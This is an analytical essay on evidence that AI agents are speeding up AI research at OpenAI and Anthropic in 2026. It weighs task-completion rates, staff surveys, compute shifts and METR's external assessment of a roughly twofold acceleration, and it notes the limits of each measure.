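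Researchers also need chips, which can move easily between projects. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted where its staff could run GPT-6 Astra as a safety measure. Over the following week, reinforcement learning on Astra-class models, which trains them by rewarding good results, used 59.2 percent less computing power. Other models used 17.2 percent more, which offset about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that total use in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by about 2 percent. Restricting one model may therefore change what researchers work on without leaving many chips idle.

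### Which tasks they finish

OpenAI also estimates how often agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. It varied widely with the kind of work:

| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79 percent |
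| Answering technical questions | 72 percent |
| Launching training runs | 35 percent |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29 percent |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25 percent |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds figures for broader categories between August and October: 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure. Agents seem to do best at reading what a system is doing and explaining it, and worse at adding something that must work with the rest of a large system.

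These rates depend on how OpenAI judged success. For its September report, it used an AI agent to classify outcomes, sorted tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, and left out those with uncertain outcomes. If uncertain outcomes are more common on hard tasks, leaving them out makes the success rate look too high.

Researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over, as OpenAI warns. Suppose they delegate only two kinds of work, monitoring training runs and writing code to serve models. At the rates in the table, increasing monitoring from a quarter of the tasks to half would raise the overall success rate from 38.5 to 52 percent, even if the agents were no better. Researchers may also give harder tasks to a model they have learned to trust, which would lower the rate.

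Even an agent that fails more often than it succeeds can save time. Suppose a researcher needs 45 minutes to brief the agent on a three-hour task and check the result, and a failed attempt leaves the whole task still to do. At March's success rate of 23 percent, delegating takes the researcher 3.06 hours on average, slightly longer than doing the task alone. At October's 46 percent, it takes 2.37 hours, a saving of about a fifth. In this example, doubling the success rate doesn't come close to doubling the researcher's output.

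AI saves people less effort if its mistakes are hard to find. According to TechRadar, work that looks finished can contain errors that take people a lot of effort to correct. People also still steer many longer tasks. In the six months before the September report, they intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

According to Anthropic's measurements, the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Leading means that Claude can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Infobae reports that every measured task had some human involvement. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

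If the 26 percent of work that Claude leads took no human time and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). For the pace to double, the remaining 74 percent would also have to go about one and a half times as fast. Any large speedup in August must therefore have come mostly from AI helping people with work they still led.

### Who had the ideas

High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text OpenAI's agents wrote in August. That share may understate the agents' role in planning, because deciding to drop a line of research can take one sentence, while the code for an experiment takes thousands of lines. So OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from.

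The researchers who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all the ideas they considered central, though AI had helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described working out some ideas in conversation with Codex. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but had started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

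These are a few employees' recollections, and people easily forget who first suggested something in a long conversation. The employees may also want credit for themselves or want their company's product to look impressive. Still, the difference between the two models is interesting because it appeared within about two months and in only one area. A rise in ideas from Codex across several areas and models would be much stronger evidence.

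Researchers also told OpenAI that agents lack "research taste", the ability to tell which questions and results are promising. One pretraining researcher thought people still judged ideas better than agents did but had no confidence that this would last.

In a separate survey, OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount or, in a different question, 30 percent of its compute. These answers give a rough estimate of the agents' value. If a team's output is proportional to its headcount and 60 people with agents match 100 without them, the agents multiply output per person by 1.67. The same calculation for compute gives 1.43. If large teams duplicate much of their work, losing people reduces output less, so the headcount figure would be lower. With a duplication penalty of 0.5,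 it is 1.29.

In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. OpenAI's safety rules use a similar comparison, classifying a model as "High" for AI self-improvement if it helps each researcher about as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first released model to meet that threshold.

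People can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. In a trial published in 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers work on 246 tasks in software they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20 percent faster. The tools dated from early 2025 and current agents are far better, so we probably can't infer much about 2026 from the slowdown. But the programmers' error is still a good reason to measure AI's effect in ways that don't depend on people's own estimates.

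### From code to finished software

AI agents can produce a great deal of working software when the job suits them. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and Anthropic bought the company behind it in late 2025. In 2026, AI ported Bun, 535,496 lines of code, to a different programming language in 11 days. A programmer who ported 500 lines a day would need more than four working years.

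Porting a program is close to an ideal task for agents. The old program determines what the new one should do in every situation, so nobody has to decide what to build, and the old program's tests can expose many of the differences. The Bun port is strong evidence that AI can do years of skilled work in days, but it provides little evidence about how quickly AI could design a program like Bun. It is also a single case that became known because it succeeded.

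Most software projects have other delays. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, as it did at the company that He and colleagues studied.

MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found increases of up to 180 percent in coding activity but only 30 percent in software releases, and that downloads hadn't risen to match. Amdahl's law can roughly reconcile the first two figures. If programmers write code 2.8 times as fast and releases come 1.3 times as often, writing code would have taken about 36 percent of the time needed for a release before AI. The rest would have gone into work that AI didn't speed up, such as deciding what to build, reviewing it and fixing what users reported.

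This calculation assumes that each release contains as much new work as before. If programmers put more work into each one, the number of releases understates the gain, but if the extra code is mostly clutter, even 30 percent may be too high. The download figure suggests that users didn't get much more of what they wanted, although a new program may take years to attract users, and people have limited time to try new software.

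### More papers on fewer topics

Science has a similar gap between individual output and collective results. Hao and colleagues found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, while the range of topics narrows. They used a language model to identify papers that relied on AI, so these figures depend on how accurately it classified the papers, not on what scientists said about themselves.

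"AI" in this study includes the machine learning that scientists used for decades before chatbots. The results therefore mostly describe AI as a tool for analysing data, and agents that run whole projects could have a different effect. The narrowing makes sense because data-analysis tools work best on questions with plenty of data, so scientists who adopt them will tend to gather around those questions.

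Kusumegi and colleagues found a much smaller increase among people who used language models for their preprints, whose output less than doubled. The two studies cover different tools and papers, and in both, scientists chose whether to use AI, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of AI's effect on a typical scientist's output.

### Are the models improving faster?

The main product of AI research is better models, so if that research has really accelerated, models should eventually improve faster. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI reports that its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its version of the index. That is 17 percent faster, but the comparison is loose because OpenAI's version uses a different set of benchmarks, including some that OpenAI developed, and its models score higher on that version than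 on Epoch AI's original.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. METR obtained such evidence between 12 August and 29 October for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most thorough outside examination of an AI company's research so far. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and staff surveys, and it interviewed about 15 people.

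METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Several other estimates of the company's acceleration exist:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Staff's reports of their own productivity | about 12 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 to 3) |
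| Anthropic's index, with unreleased models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index when Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| Different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other companies' models | 1.4 times |

The last two rows come from Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. This may be because Anthropic started behind its rivals, in which case some of its acceleration was catching up and didn't speed up the field as a whole.

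The staff estimate comes from informal polls on Slack. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that it is an average for people using the company's most capable internal model, and is double what staff reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because faster individuals don't make a whole company equally fast. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, citing the survey's sample size and framing, and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

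A twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company could both be real. By Amdahl's law, this would happen if the work that sped up had accounted for about 55 percent of the time progress took, and the rest, such as waiting for training runs, went no faster. It seems at least as likely that the staff exaggerated.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speedup, though other causes probably played a larger role in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, and AI multiplied that by 1.67. This matches the value implied by what OpenAI's staff would trade for their agents. Both figures are too uncertain for the match to mean much, but they are some evidence that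 the gain is well below the twelvefold one in the polls.

Anthropic's position changed little in substance, though its public wording had been more cautious. In August it wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of that report, which METR read. The private version's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called a speedup above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

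### How far to trust the doubling

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions match his own. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check but argues the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable motive, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement, and METR says much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.

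The visible evidence also has weaknesses. Anthropic's index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may be improving more slowly at messier work. METR thinks growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to the normal rate look like an acceleration.

The public record contains little sign of an acceleration across the field, which is the best argument against one. Epoch AI's index has kept about the same pace for two years while AI companies increasingly used AI in their research. In September, Ramez Naam asked where the intelligence explosion was and interpreted the results of OpenAI's models on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's November figures weaken that interpretation, since the success rate on short tasks doubled between March and October. But the figures come from tasks that staff chose to delegate, so they can't fully replace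 a fixed test.

Those who believe progress has accelerated answer that the newest models aren't public. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that, judging by released models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument is harder to maintain when the unreleased models are included, and including them raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. If the unreleased models are as good as METR's figures suggest, later public models should push Epoch AI's index above its trend, and outsiders will be able to check whether that happens.

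Progress can also accelerate for reasons other than AI. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, and agents could do very little research at that time. A similar acceleration at one company in 2026 therefore doesn't prove that AI was the cause. METR's case rests on ruling out training compute as the cause and on what it learned about how Anthropic's staff work, much of which is redacted.

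Even if AI has doubled the pace of research, the pace may not keep rising. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better models speed up research too little for progress to keep accelerating on its own. This is compatible with METR's finding, because better tools can double the speed of research once without each improvement being enough to produce the next. The estimate relies on engineers' reports, and if the engineers exaggerate, better models speed up research even less.

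METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. thezvi reads the findings as a warning that, on a simple extrapolation, fully self-improving AI could arrive within a year, but allows that the estimates may be wrong or that a bottleneck may appear. The forecasts in that post show that expert opinion is unsettled. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

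None of these estimates for Anthropic covers research outside AI. AI companies have chips for experiments, automatic tests for much of their work and staff who build the tools they use. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are the clearest sign that AI can produce results elsewhere, but mathematicians can also check proofs with Lean and don't have to wait for experiments. Measuring the effect on biology or materials science would require records of how many projects start, how long each stage lasts and how many succeed, both from laboratories that adopt agents and from similar ones that don't. Some of those projects will take years, so even a large effect that began in 2026 might not appear in their results until the end of the decade.
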